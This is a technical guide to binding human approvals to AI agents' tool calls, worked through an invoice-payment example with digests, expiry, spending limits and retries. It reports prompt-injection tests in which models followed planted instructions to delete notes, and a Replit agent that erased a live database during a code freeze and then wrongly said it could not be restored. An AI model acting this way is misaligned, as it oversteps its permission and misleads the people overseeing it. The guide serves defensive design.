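Searching the text of a tool call for dangerous words is unreliable. A filter that looks for "delete" in SQL would miss a call to a stored procedure named "monthly_cleanup" that deletes half a table, and it would block a harmless search for deleted invoices.

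The best remedy is usually a narrower tool. If the accounts-payable agent has an SQL tool because it needs to mark invoices as paid, the developer can replace it with one that takes an invoice number and can only mark that invoice as paid. A payment tool could also take just an invoice number. The server would read the amount from the matched invoice and the account from the supplier register, so the model couldn't choose either. If the agent needs SQL only for searching, the company can run the tool under a read-only database account, so that the database rejects any statement that would change data.

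If a general tool has to stay, the software can show the reviewer a *preview* of what the call would change. For example, many databases can run a deletion inside a transaction, report how many records it removed, and then cancel it. In Pan and Hou's system, 25 of the 85 tools offer a preview, including those that publish to every store or can't be undone. A preview is only a prediction, because the data may change before the real call runs. A trial run can also have lasting effects, such as an email that the database sends automatically and that canceling the transaction can't undo. For outside services that nobody at the company can inspect, Zhou and Zhang suggest trying calls in a sandbox, tracking what data they send out, and marking any remaining uncertainty in the description.

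A call belongs in the highest tier when the software can't work out what it will do. Ana's company refuses such calls because its authority table has no row for shell commands. A company that uses agents to maintain servers can't refuse every shell command, so it may require two people to approve each one. The second approver adds little if neither person can tell what the script does, so the server should at least show them the script.

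Approval to start another agent should cover only the start, because no preview can list calls that the new agent hasn't chosen yet. The OpenAI Agents SDK lets a developer require approval both for the call that starts a nested agent and for the tools inside it. Requests to approve those tool calls appear in the outer run, where the application can check each one against the authority table. If the developer requires approval only for the outer call, someone who approves "ask the payments agent to settle the printer's account" has in practice approved whatever amount the payments agent chooses.

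### What a tool's own risk label can tell

Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. An MCP server can attach annotations to a tool, such as a hint that it is read-only or destructive. These annotations are often missing, which limits how much work they can save in setting the tier. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations of any kind on only 325 of 1,856 tools.

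Under the MCP specification, applications are to distrust a tool's annotations unless they trust the server, and to treat a tool without annotations as destructive. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how 41 open-source applications and developer kits handle MCP calls. In 39 of them, labeling a tool destructive did not change whether a person had to approve the call, and 32 had no approval step by default. An estimated 90% of destructive tools in the official MCP registry also had no confirmation on the server's side. According to one server's documentation, the server skipped its own confirmation because MCP applications ask the user.

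Yao and colleagues then paired destructive tools with 25 of the applications and found that 60.7% of the pairs would run without enforced human approval. If every application asked for approval unless a tool was labeled read-only or non-destructive, this share would fall to 5.4%. The remaining pairs involve destructive tools labeled as safe. The study assumed honest servers, so these labels are presumably mistakes, but a dishonest server could attach the same label to any tool. The stricter rule would also create many more prompts. Among harmless tools that the study's software had flagged as possibly destructive, the share of pairs requiring user approval would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

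The company can safely act on a tool provider's label that warns of danger, because the provider gains little by exaggerating and the worst result is an unnecessary review. The company should also treat a missing label as a warning. A label that claims safety should lower the tier only after someone at the company has reviewed that version of the tool, and by then the company can rely on its own record of the review.

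Some tools run only if the call includes an argument such as `confirm=true`. The model writes this argument, so it doesn't show that a person approved the call. Yao and colleagues planted instructions to delete a note and tested models on a tool with such a flag. Even when the planted text didn't mention the flag, the models set it and completed 127 of 169 attempted deletions. *Concordat* (2026) describes agent software with a sounder design, in which the model can request a human decision but only a function supplied by the application can return one. The server should ignore confirmation flags when it checks whether anyone has approved a call.

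### When a reviewer edits the arguments

When a reviewer edits a tool call's arguments, the server has to check the edited call as a new action. In TanStack AI, a reviewer can approve a call and supply `editedArgs`, which completely replace the original arguments. The library checks the new arguments against the tool's schema just before the tool runs. The schema for the transfer tool in its guide requires a positive amount and a recipient that isn't blank, so if Ben approved the €4,200 payment but changed the amount to €42,000, the edited call would still pass.

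The missing check belongs in the server code that receives the decision. If the request contains edited arguments, the server should repeat the whole procedure on them, starting with parsing, and check the new amount against Ben's limit. TanStack AI also passes the final arguments to the tool's own function, whether or not anyone edited them, so a developer can repeat the check there as a safeguard. That shouldn't be the only check, because the library has already used the approval by then. An edit that fails the schema also uses up the approval, and the call returns an error to the model. If the authority check fails, it is better to leave the original call pending so that Chloe can still decide on it.

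Editing also lets an approver act as a requester. If Chloe changes the recipient of a payment and approves it, she has decided both where the money goes and whether to send it, which separation of duties is meant to prevent. The company could let approvers correct a reference number or reduce an amount, but send any change of recipient or increase in amount to another approver. Reductions also need some care, because Ben could get around his limit by cutting the €18,400 payment to €4,000 and approving the rest in pieces over the following days.

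### When a reviewer chooses "always approve"

The OpenAI Agents SDK has an `alwaysApprove` option, which may appeal to a reviewer who is tired of prompts. It keeps a tool approved for the rest of the run, even if the application saves the run and resumes it later. If Ben used it on the €4,200 payment, the agent could then make the €18,400 payment through the same tool without asking anyone.

The server should separate "always approve" into two decisions, an approval of the present call, which Ben may give, and a standing approval for future calls. A standing approval for the whole payment tool would cover payments of any size, which nobody at the company can approve alone, so the server should refuse it. Ben could still give a narrow standing approval for a regular bill within his limit. The server should store this approval outside the run, check every later call against it, and count payments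 made under it towards Ben's limit.

ToolFence reuses earlier decisions in another way. When a legitimate step is missing from its original plan, a separate language model reviews it. If the model approves, the system stores the pattern but not the values, for example a transfer whose amount and recipient both come from the user's request. In a later session, a transfer to somebody else can match this pattern without a new review. This halved the number of reviews while attack success stayed near zero. It suits a personal assistant whose user is authorized to spend the money. In Ana's case, a payment could match the pattern because she typed both the amount and the recipient, even though the company hadn't agreed to pay.

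### Payments that add up

Four payments of €4,600 total €18,400. Each is within Ben's limit of €5,000, so checking each call separately would let him approve all four. Under the company's daily limit per supplier, he can approve only the first, because the second would bring the total to €9,200, which is over that limit.

If the agent proposes the payments on four different days, however, each falls within a fresh daily limit. The server can close this gap by also looking at what the payment is for. All four payments settle one invoice, so the server should compare Ben's limit with the larger of two amounts:

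*the supplier's total for the day, including this payment*

*the full value of the invoice*

The second amount is €18,400 from the start, and all four payments go to Chloe. A supplier could still split the work into four invoices. A limit on the total per order or per month would catch that, but it would also send more routine bills to Chloe, so the company has to decide how far back to count.

A running total can fail to enforce the limit when two approvals arrive at once. Suppose Ben approves two of the payments at the same moment in separate browser windows. Each check reads a total of zero, adds €4,600 and passes, so €9,200 goes out. The pseudocode prevents this by reading the total, testing the limit and recording the new amount in one step that no other request can interrupt. The second check then has to wait, and it reads a total that already includes the first €4,600.

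*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running agents under budgets, names the two kinds of check. A *preflight* check tests whether an operation would fit within the budget, without setting anything aside. A *reservation* sets aside the maximum the operation could use, which the system later replaces with the actual figure. If the operation certainly never started, the system releases the reservation. A preflight check is enough to grey out a button on Ben's screen, but the server needs a reservation to accept his decision safely.

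Delegation can break a limit in the same way. If an agent with a €5,000 budget starts two others and gives each a €5,000 budget, the two can spend €10,000 between them without either exceeding its limit. Some delegation schemes rely on the application to prevent this. In *AIP* (2026), a protocol for passing authority between agents, each credential carries a maximum amount, but the service that checks it doesn't keep a running balance. Concordat instead subtracts the new agent's budget from that of the agent that started it. An early version accepted negative amounts, so handing over a negative budget increased the original one, but the next version fixed this. A payment server can have the same flaw if it counts a credit note as a payment of −€3,000, which lets Ben spend an extra €3,000. Totals should include only positive amounts, and refunds should have their own tool and rule.

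### Research systems that check arguments

Several research projects have built general versions of these checks, mainly to stop planted instructions from taking over an agent. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, express a policy as a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. In slightly simplified notation, Ben's authority over single payments might look like this:

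```
forbid pay_supplier when { account in blocked_accounts }
allow  pay_supplier when { amount <= 5000 and account in supplier_register }
```

Progent applies the "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. Ordinary code compares the values, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same decision. When Progent blocks a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user, or return a message so that the agent tries something else.

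Writing such rules by hand for every task would take too long, so a language model writes them from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. The model may read planted text while revising the rules, so Progent passes each revision to a solver, a program that can prove whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. If they wouldn't, the revision takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval, which was the case for only 6% of revisions on AgentDojo.

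| System | Benchmark | Successful attacks without it | Successful attacks with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Progent | ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| ToolFence | AgentDojo | 21.2% | 0% |
| ToolFence | ASB | 40.2% | 4.2% |
| ToolFence | MCPTox | 38.1% | 6.1% |
| ToolFence | AgentLAB | 76.3% | 29.4% |

The two systems' figures aren't directly comparable, because the teams used different language models and attacks. The ToolFence rows are for Qwen3-max. For their main results, Shi and colleagues also pessimistically assumed that the user approves every revision without thinking. When a person reviewed the first policy and every later expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

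In most of Progent's remaining failures on ASB, the attacker's tool had a name and description very similar to those of a legitimate one. Shi and colleagues doubt that even people could tell such tools apart without knowing which to trust. A list of reviewed tools and providers supplies that knowledge, and rules written by hand brought the attack success rate to zero. AgentLAB's attacks unfold over many steps that each look legitimate, and ToolFence still let more than a quarter of them succeed.

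*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for covering only tool calls, so an attack on what the agent tells its user goes undetected. It also objects that the revisions depend on a model to filter out malicious instructions. This second criticism applies to a version without the solver. Adding the solver only partly addresses it, because the solver can identify an expansion but can't determine whether it is justified. Someone still has to decide whether to allow it, and in Progent's main experiments every expansion was approved.

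Progent's rules also compare the arguments of one call with fixed values and keep no running total, so the rule above would allow all four payments of €4,600. ToolFence gives each permission a number of uses and reserves one in the same step as the check, before the call runs. Because it counts calls and not amounts, a limit in euros would have to be added.

These experiments all treat the user's request as the source of authority and measure whether an attacker can make the agent depart from it. But the agent could follow Ana's request exactly and still make a payment that she had no right to release. To use such rules for approvals, a developer would have to look up the limits for whoever is answering in the authority table and apply them when the decision arrives. The limit would be 5,000 for Ben and 50,000 for Chloe, and Ana would have no "allow" rule.

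## Keeping an approval tied to the action until it runs

At ten in the morning, Chloe approves the €18,400 payment. The server confirms that she is a senior payment approver, that the amount is within her limit and that the call matches the one in its own store. But the company sends its payments to the bank in one batch at four. Before then, the supplier may change banks, Ana may find that the invoice is a duplicate, or Chloe may leave the company. If the server relies only on the morning's check, it can release a payment that nobody would still approve.

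A time-of-check to time-of-use fault occurs when software checks a fact, the fact changes, and the software acts on the earlier result. Approval steps are prone to this fault because people take time to answer. In Pan and Hou's work-order system, the agent can work on other tasks while a call waits for approval, so the agent itself may change the records the call depends on.

*Binding* means tying a decision to one exact action, so that it authorises nothing else. Binding requires a record of what the reviewer agreed to and a second check just before the action runs. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites several papers from the same year on failures to tie approvals to execution, including in coding agents.

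### What the decision record holds

| Field | Chloe's approval | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Call identifier | Pending action 3381 | The server applies her answer to another call |
| Digest of the tool and its arguments | a41c… | The call changes after she approves it and still runs |
| What she saw | A copy of the approval card | She approves a summary that left out the account |
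| Reviewer | Chloe, from her signed-in session | Nobody can establish who agreed |
| Basis of her authority | Senior payment approver, up to €50,000, authority table version 12 | The server can't check whether she still has the authority she used |
| Expiry | 17:00 the same day | The approval releases a payment months later |
| Single use | Not yet used | One approval releases two payments |

A *digest*, or hash, is a short value that a program computes from data of any length. Digests are easy to compare and to pass between programs. With a standard method like SHA-256, changing one digit of an account number produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second call with the same digest. The server should also keep the full call, because auditors can't read the amount from the digest.

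The same payment must always produce the same digest. The amounts 18400 and 18400.00 are equal as numbers but differ as text, and two programs may list the arguments in different orders. So the server should compute the digest from the parsed values, in a fixed order, after it has found the exact supplier and account. For a payment, the digest should cover the tool's provider, name and version, the supplier's record, the account, the amount, the currency and the invoice.

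In its TYPO3 extension nr-llm, Netresearch uses the same code to compute the digest for the approval screen and the later check, since two separate versions could end up comparing different things. The digest covers only the pending calls. The transcript and the run's counters change every round, so including them would make every approval out of date.

The digest also shows which version of a call the reviewer had on screen. The server sends it to the browser with the payment details, and the browser returns it with the decision. If Chloe left the page open while the agent replaced the call, the returned digest won't match the stored call, and the server can ask her to review the new one.

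nr-llm originally made this comparison on only one of its two approval surfaces. The other sent no digest, so a user could approve calls that it had never displayed. Since the repair in August 2026, both surfaces pass the digest to the same check, and nr-llm refuses any decision that arrives without one.

A digest can match even if the approval card was unclear. If the card read "pay the printer's invoice" and omitted the account number, Chloe approved less than the digest covers. Keeping a copy of the card makes it possible to check what she saw.

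An approval needs an expiry because the reviewer judged the circumstances at the time. The sample record in UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, expires after 15 minutes. With that limit, Chloe's approval would lapse long before the four o'clock batch, so the company has to set an expiry that fits its own process. If a request expires before anyone answers, the server should treat it as unapproved. UT Austin warns against treating an operator's unavailability as implied permission.

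An approval needs to be limited to one use because two legitimate payments can be identical. If the company owes the same supplier €18,400 again next month, the two payments may differ only in their invoice numbers, and a digest that omitted the invoice number would match the old approval. UT Austin's record includes a *nonce*, a random value that the server accepts only once. A company that keeps its records in one database can also prevent reuse by marking the approval as used.

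None of these fields helps if the agent can write the record itself, so the agent's service account should be able to read decisions but not create or change them. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a stronger arrangement, in which the approver signs the record with a key they hold. The signed data include the action's hash, a reference to the policy, a nonce, a validity period and the intended recipient. A payment service could then verify Chloe's approval without trusting the agent's server. The proposal is an individual company's draft, not an adopted internet standard.

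### The EU rule for payments

European law already requires a form of binding when people confirm online payments. The rule, called *dynamic linking*, is in Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389. It applies to remote electronic payments for which the payment provider uses strong customer authentication, which means checking at least two independent proofs of identity.

Under *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the chapter that contains Article 5, the provider must tell the payer the amount and the payee. It must generate an authentication code specific to both, accept the code only for the amount and payee the payer agreed to, and invalidate the code if either changes. The provider must also protect the information on the payer's screen against tampering from the code's creation to its use. A recital in the Official Journal of the European Union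 (2018) requires no particular technology, so a provider may use one-time passwords, digital signatures or other cryptographic methods.

The rule is a good model for the accounts-payable agent, but the company should bind the approval to more than Article 5 lists. The article mentions the payee but not an account number. A supplier can change accounts and remain the same payee, so the company's digest has to include the account.

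Approval for a batch of payments also needs to specify which amount goes to which payee. If a payer agrees to several payments at once, the article requires a code specific to their total and to the payees. Ana's two payments total €22,600. If someone swapped the amounts, so that the known supplier received €18,400 and the new one €4,200, the total and the payees would be unchanged. A separate digest for each payment would reveal the swap.

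Article 5 also concerns the payer's agreement with a payment provider. It doesn't determine which of a company's employees may give that agreement, so the company still needs the authority table.

### When the account number changes

Suppose Chloe approves the payment at ten, as before. At two, after a letter arrives in the afternoon post, Eli approves a change to the same supplier's bank details. At four, the server prepares the batch and looks up the supplier's account again.

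| | Approved at 10:00 | About to run at 16:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | `pay_supplier`, version 3 | `pay_supplier`, version 3 |
| Supplier | Record 2071 | Record 2071 |
| Invoice | 5518 | 5518 |
| Amount | €18,400 | €18,400 |
| Account | Ending 0417 | Ending 9930 |
| Digest (invented and shortened) | a41c… | 7be2… |

The digests differ, so the server holds the payment. Chloe and Eli each acted within their authority, but nobody has agreed to pay €18,400 into the account ending 9930. Without the second comparison, the payment would go there with Chloe's valid approval attached.

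The server then closes the old approval and releases the €18,400 it had set aside in the supplier's daily total. It creates a new pending action and sends it to Chloe with the old and new accounts side by side. She can ask Eli how he confirmed the change before she decides. The old approval should stay closed even if the account number later changes back. Otherwise, the record would show an approval that ended and restarted without anyone deciding that it should.

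When a call needs approval, Pan and Hou's system saves a snapshot of the tool's name, the parameters, the records it found and the risk assessment. After the approval, the system loads the snapshot and continues from where it stopped. This prevents the parameters from changing while the call waits.

In Chloe's case, if the software paid from a snapshot that contained the account number, the money would go to the old account. That would be the right account if the afternoon's letter was a forgery, but if the letter was genuine and the supplier has closed the old account, the payment would fail or go astray. The software can't determine from the two numbers whether the letter is genuine. It should compare the snapshot of what Chloe approved with the current record and return any difference to her.

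### What to check again before the action runs

An approval also depends on facts outside the call, which the digest doesn't cover. UT Austin recommends storing these facts as preconditions and checking them as late as possible before the action runs.

| What may have changed | Example | What the server checks |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's authority | Chloe moved to another department at noon | Her current role and limit |
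| The use of the limit | Someone paid the same supplier €35,000 directly in the payment system | The supplier's total for the day, including payments made outside the agent |
| The balance | A tax payment left too little in the account | Whether enough would remain after this payment |
| The request | Ana cancelled it because the invoice was a duplicate | The status of the pending action and of the invoice |

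Withdrawn authority is the least obvious of these reasons to refuse an approved action. The company may have removed Chloe's authority because someone stole her password or because she was approving fraudulent invoices. If she only changed jobs, the company could reasonably let her approval stand, since she had the authority when she gave it, but the server usually won't know why her authority was removed. Refusing the payment means another senior approver has to review it, which is a small burden compared with releasing a payment that a thief approved. The end of her working day shouldn't count as a withdrawal, because a payment she approves in the afternoon may not run until the evening.

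The server added €18,400 to the supplier's total when Chloe approved the payment, so it should leave out that reservation when it checks the limit again at four. Otherwise it will count the payment twice. The error would do no harm for this payment, but a €30,000 payment would count as €60,000 and exceed her limit. In the table's example, this payment and the €35,000 one total €53,400, so this payment now needs two approvers. The server can keep Chloe's approval as the first of the two only if company policy allows her to have given it without knowing about the other payment. Otherwise it should ask her again.

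The balance check should use a threshold. If the company requires at least €100,000 to remain in the account, a fall from €900,000 to €890,000 shouldn't send anything back to Chloe. A condition that fails on every small change would encourage reviewers to approve out of habit. A precondition is useful if its failure would have changed the reviewer's decision.

A cancellation has to update the stored action. If Ana types "don't pay the printer after all", the payment can still run from the approved record even if the model interprets her message correctly. The server should provide a cancel function that changes the action's status, and the agent should call it when a user withdraws a request. The server should also check that the invoice is still unpaid before paying it, because someone may have paid it another way without telling the agent.

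The second check can look like this:

```
run(action_id):
    balance = current balance from the bank
    in one step:
        action = load(action_id)
        decision = action.decision
        require action.status is "approved"
        require now < decision.expires_at
        require digest(resolve(action)) == decision.digest
        require decision.reviewer still has decision.authority
        require supplier total, balance and invoice allow the payment
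        set action.status to "running"
    result = pay(action, key = action_id)
    store result
```

If the action is already running or someone has cancelled it, the server stops there. If another requirement fails, the server returns the action for a new decision and gives the reason. It should also refuse to pay when it can't complete a check, for example because the staff directory is offline. Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records*, a list of design choices for its agent governance software, includes "Fail closed on policy evaluation errors" as an accepted decision.

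A small gap remains between the last check and the payment. If the tool and the records share a database, the developer can close the gap by putting the check and the change in one transaction. That transaction can't cover an outside bank, so the account balance may change after the server reads it. The company can reduce that risk by having the bank enforce a minimum balance, if the bank offers this.

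### Double clicks, retries and restarts

If Chloe double-clicks "approve", her browser may send two identical requests. The server should change the action from "pending" to "approved" in one step that succeeds only if the action is still pending. The second request then changes nothing, and the server can return the result of the first.

ProjectDiscovery, a security software company, documents this kind of guard in *Approve or decline a suspended tool call*. The server moves a paused task from "suspended" to "resuming" in one step, so two approvals can't both resume it. In the same step, it checks that the identifier in the request exactly matches the pending call. Some older tasks have no stored identifier, and the server may resume those without the check. A company adding this check to an existing system would do better to cancel such tasks and have the agent propose the calls again.

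The guard can still fail if the server compares the digest too early. Suppose two reviewers open the same nr-llm run, and the first approves the pending calls. Just before those calls run, the server checks the second reviewer's request against them and finds a match. The calls then run, and the agent pauses again with new ones. If the server now lets the second request resume the run, it will release calls that the second reviewer has never seen. Netresearch therefore makes the server claim the run first, which blocks any other request, then reload the pending calls and compare the digest. If the digest doesn't match, the server releases its claim and the run waits for a new decision.

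Retries can also repeat an action that has already run. If the server sends the €18,400 payment to the bank and the connection fails before the bank answers, trying again may pay twice, while giving up may leave the payment unmade. The usual solution is an *idempotency key*, an identifier that the server attaches to every attempt at the same payment. When the bank receives the same key again, it returns the first result instead of paying again.

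Pan and Hou require such keys for every tool that changes something. Their system computes the key from selected parameters and, by default, stores it for 24 hours. This works well when an agent repeats a request by mistake, but less well for payments. Two genuine payments on the same day could share a key if the selected parameters omit the invoice, and the second would not be sent. A retry after 24 hours would count as a new request and could pay the supplier again. Using the pending action's identifier as the key prevents the first problem. To prevent the second, the payment service has to store the key for as long as a retry is possible.

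A retry doesn't need a new approval, because it is another attempt at the same action. The approval's single use begins when the server sets the status to "running", and every later attempt belongs to that use. If the server restarts after a crash and finds an action marked "running", it should ask the bank what happened to the payment with that action's key. The server can safely release the reserved amount only if the bank confirms that it never received the payment. If the bank can't answer, a person has to look at the account.

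The record of the decision has to survive a crash as well. In nr-llm, a failure to save the approval once produced only a warning, and the approved call ran anyway, so nobody could establish who had approved it. nr-llm now refuses to run any call that changes something if it can't store the approval. It still accepts a rejection that it can't record, since a rejection runs nothing.

When the action finishes, the server should store the bank's reference and confirmation next to the approval. The agent's own account isn't a substitute for these records. UT Austin describes a July 2025 incident in which an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database during a code freeze. Nobody had seen the exact command before it ran. The agent then claimed that the data couldn't be restored, but a restore worked.

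### How far existing designs bind an approval

Companies may also need to send approvals between agents. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a common format for passing tasks between agents. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), A2A version 1.0.0 lets an agent stop partway through a task and ask for authorisation. The request can travel back along a chain of agents until it reaches someone who can decide. The specification explicitly leaves open what the permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it.

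The paused state therefore signals to the other agents that a task is waiting, but a message that resumes the task doesn't by itself establish anyone's authority. If Ana's agent passed the €18,400 payment to a separate payments agent, it would also have to send Chloe's answer with a decision record that the payments agent could verify. AGNTCY argues that this requires a verifiable identity for each agent and permissions limited to one task. It has an interest in that answer because it promotes its own identity system for agents, but its description of the gap doesn't depend on that system.

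| Design | What the approval covers | What happens after a change | What the company has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU payment rule | The amount and the payee | The code becomes invalid | The account number, and who in the company may approve |
| ProjectDiscovery | The identifier of one call | The server rejects a different identifier | A digest, in case the arguments change under the same identifier |
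| Pan and Hou | A snapshot of the call and the records it found | The call in the snapshot runs | A comparison with current records |
| Netresearch | A digest of all pending calls in one turn | The run waits for a new decision | A separate decision for each call |
| UT Austin | A digest of one action and its preconditions | The program stops and prepares a new request | The company's own limits and running totals |
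| A2A | Left open | Left open | The whole decision record |

ProjectDiscovery's documentation mentions no digest of the arguments. Matching the identifier is enough if the server never changes a stored call and gives every revised call a new identifier. The digest protects the company if a developer later breaks that rule. If the agent finds a mismatch after receiving the decision, ProjectDiscovery's server still returns the ordinary success code and puts the failure in the response body. An application that reads only the code would tell Chloe that her approval had worked.

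### Whether decisions control what runs

In November 2026, Deng and colleagues tested whether agents stop after a rejection and finish the work after an approval. They treat these as separate duties. An agent must never carry out a rejected action, even if it reverses the action later. It must also complete every approved action within a set number of turns, provided that the action is still possible and its conditions still hold. The work outstanding at any moment is

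*the actions approved in the latest decision − the actions already completed*

Measuring only the first duty would give a perfect score to an agent that never did anything.

For the main test, the researchers used the tools of a simulated online shop. They prepared 100 cases for each of three models, GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, and ran every case once with an approval and once with a rejection. They then checked the shop's data for changes instead of relying on the agent's final message or another model's opinion.

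| Test | Rejected actions that ran | Approved actions left unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Three models in the simulated shop | 0 of 300 | 7 of 300 |
| CrewAI, an agent framework, resuming after a pause | 0 of 672 | 336 of 672 |
| Public workflows for n8n, an automation tool | 4 of 59 | Not counted |

The models did well, leaving only seven cases unfinished. In most of those, the model asked again about something the user had already approved. One of these repeat requests was arguably right, because the model had found a price difference to disclose. Of a further 3,300 runs with approvals only, 68 remained unfinished. On a subset of tasks, all three models scored 150 out of 150 when given a running list of approved and completed work, but so few tasks improved that chance could explain the difference.

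The surrounding software caused larger losses. CrewAI saved the approvals, but when parallel branches of work had paused, it didn't always put the approved step back in its schedule. After the researchers fixed the scheduling in a copy of the code, all 672 approved actions finished. In Google's Agent Development Kit, when a user approved two cancellations in one reply, only one went through. This happened in all three tasks and with every model, but not when the user approved the cancellations in separate replies.

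Lost approvals can lead to duplicate payments as well as late ones. If Chloe's approved payment never goes out, Ana will probably ask the agent to prepare it again. If the first one then runs after a later restart, the company pays twice, unless the server checks the invoice's status before each payment.

Tests of Agno, another framework, showed the fault that a second check is meant to catch. A user approved a bank transfer on the condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another authorised payment then settled, so the condition no longer held, but Agno still made the transfer in all four cases with each model. In four other cases per model, the user withdrew approval for a transfer in the message that resumed the run, but Agno made the transfer before it processed the message.

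All the rejected actions that still ran were in the n8n workflows. Three workflows continued to the protected step without checking whether the answer was yes or no. The fourth correctly followed its rejection branch but then set the record's status to "Approved", and changing that word fixed it. All four contained an approval step, so a reviewer who checked only that one existed would have passed them.

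These figures don't show how often the faults occur in practice, because Deng and colleagues chose cases likely to reveal problems. Approvals failed in half of the 672 approved CrewAI runs, but those runs repeat 42 proposals under different conditions. The Agno result rests on four cases per model, and the researchers had to adapt the procedure for two of the models. They chose n8n workflows with easily interpreted approval paths from a collection of 5,606, and the 95% interval for the failure rate is 2.7% to 16.2%. The zero result for rejected actions is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.7% for any one model.

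Each framework result applies to a particular version, and a later release may have fixed the fault. The study also assumed every approval was valid and didn't test whether the approver had the authority to give it.

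## Getting a decision from someone outside the conversation

Chloe has to be able to respond to the approval request before the server can check her authority. She is allowed to approve the €18,400 payment but not to read Ana's conversation, which is where many applications put the approve button.

If Ana shared the conversation, Chloe could also read about a colleague's expense claim and a dispute with the cleaning company, which she doesn't need to know about to decide on a printer's invoice. It is better to give each pending action its own page, with an access rule that lets people open it if the authority table allows them to decide on that action. When Chloe answers, the company's server checks her authority and then uses its own credentials to resume the conversation, so Chloe never needs access to it.

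### Writing a request that stands alone

Chloe must then decide from the request alone. PromptQL's *How to Make an AI Wait for Human Approval Before Acting* (2026), a software vendor's guide, recommends showing the target, its current state, the exact change and the reason. *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, by the behavioural scientist Tsipursky, recommends also showing the money or data at stake and the consequences of going ahead. For a payment, Chloe also needs the evidence and a way to undo the action.

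| Part | What Chloe sees | Where the server gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Supplier record 2071, invoice 5518, account ending 0417 | The stored call and the supplier register |
| Current state | Invoice unpaid, no earlier payments to this supplier, nothing else approved for it today | The payment system |
| Exact change | Pay €18,400 in today's 16:00 batch | The stored call |
| Reason | Ana requested it, and the invoice matches order 7702 | The requester's record and the order system |
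| Evidence | The invoice, the order, the delivery record and Eli's approval of the account | Links to the original records |
| Way to undo | Cancel before 16:00. After that, the company may not get the money back | Text the company wrote for this tool |

The developer should build this page from a fixed list of fields for each tool, not by removing sensitive passages from the conversation. To remove them, the software would have to recognise every one. A fixed list leaves out whatever the developer didn't choose to include.

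If the model writes the reason, that is where a leak is most likely. The model might explain that Ana wants the printer paid early because the cleaning company is already threatening to sue. A similar worry came up at Meta, which tested having human contractors make phone calls that its agent Muse couldn't complete. In *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, Shivam cites a Reuters report in which an employee called the company "one bug away from unnecessary information being leaked to human callers". Like an outside approver, the contractors received context from someone else's exchange with an agent, though they weren't approving anything.

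PromptQL also advises linking to the conversation the proposal came from. For Chloe, that link would either fail or expose the whole conversation. Links to the invoice and the order work better because the accounting system can apply her permissions when she opens them.

Other people may see the notification on a locked phone screen or in a Slack channel with 40 members, so it should contain only a short message such as "A payment needs your decision." The details can go on a page that requires the approver to sign in.

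### What a short request can miss

If the agent writes the request, it may leave out a fact that would have changed Chloe's mind, or repeat the persuasive wording of a forged letter. Gervais argues in *What proof of human presence must mean* that the critical details on an approval screen should come from the same structured description that the execution service will enforce. The agent may explain its recommendation, but its assurance that a transfer is safe can't replace the facts. The server can show the facts it looked up itself, with the agent's explanation below them in a separate box labelled as the agent's.

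Systems of record also have gaps. Suppose Ana told the agent that two of the printer's twelve boxes arrived damaged, and nobody updated the delivery record. The request shows a complete delivery, so Chloe approves the full amount. She would have caught the problem if she had read the conversation.

This is a good reason to give approvers more context, but that doesn't require showing them the whole conversation. Before sending the request, the software can show it to Ana and ask whether the approver should know anything else. If the conversation itself is the evidence, as when an agent proposes a refund because of a customer's complaint, the request should include the relevant messages word for word.

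Chloe should also be able to ask for more information. Tsipursky recommends a visible way to refuse, ask a question, or send the decision to someone with different authority. Her question could go to Ana, who answers it or releases a particular message while the payment stays pending. The server should keep the question and answer with the decision. Ana may well pick the messages that favour her request, so Chloe should reject the payment if she isn't satisfied with the answer. If approvers keep asking the same question, the developer should add the answer to the request.

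### Reaching another person's phone

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is a standard way for an application to ask an identity provider, the service that signs people in, to contact someone on a separate device. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter et al., 2021) uses "consumption device" for the device where the request begins and "authentication device" for the one where the person answers. The person who answers need not control the consumption device. In one of the paper's examples, a bank teller starts the request and the customer answers it.

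A tutorial from the identity provider Auth0 (2025) uses CIBA to get one employee's approval for another's request. Its example is a LangGraph agent at a fictional zoo, where any employee may report an emergency but only a designated coordinator may start the emergency protocol.

1. An employee tells the agent that an animal has escaped, and the model calls the tool that starts the protocol.
2. Before the tool runs, Auth0's library sends a request to Auth0. The request names the coordinator, whose user ID is in the program's settings, and asks for a permission called `emergency:start`.
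3. Auth0 returns an identifier for the request and sends a notification to the coordinator's phone.
4. The coordinator approves or rejects the request there.
5. The agent's software collects the answer. CIBA lets it ask repeatedly (poll), wait for a signal and then fetch the result (ping), or receive the result directly (push). Auth0 describes polling in its documentation.
6. After an approval, Auth0 issues an access token, a credential carrying the coordinator's `emergency:start` permission. The tool's code uses it to call the zoo's server, and the model never handles it.

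In the tutorial's first version, the program waits at step 5. Auth0's documentation recommends this only for development, because the waiting process could crash or time out before anyone answers. The later version pauses the LangGraph run instead. The developer has to run another service that watches for answers and resumes the run. Without that service, the protocol won't start even after the coordinator approves it.

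This design correctly separates access to the conversation from the authority to approve an action. The employee can report the emergency without having authority to close the zoo, and the coordinator can authorise the closure without opening the employee's conversation. The coordinator's authority comes from a permission that an administrator assigned.

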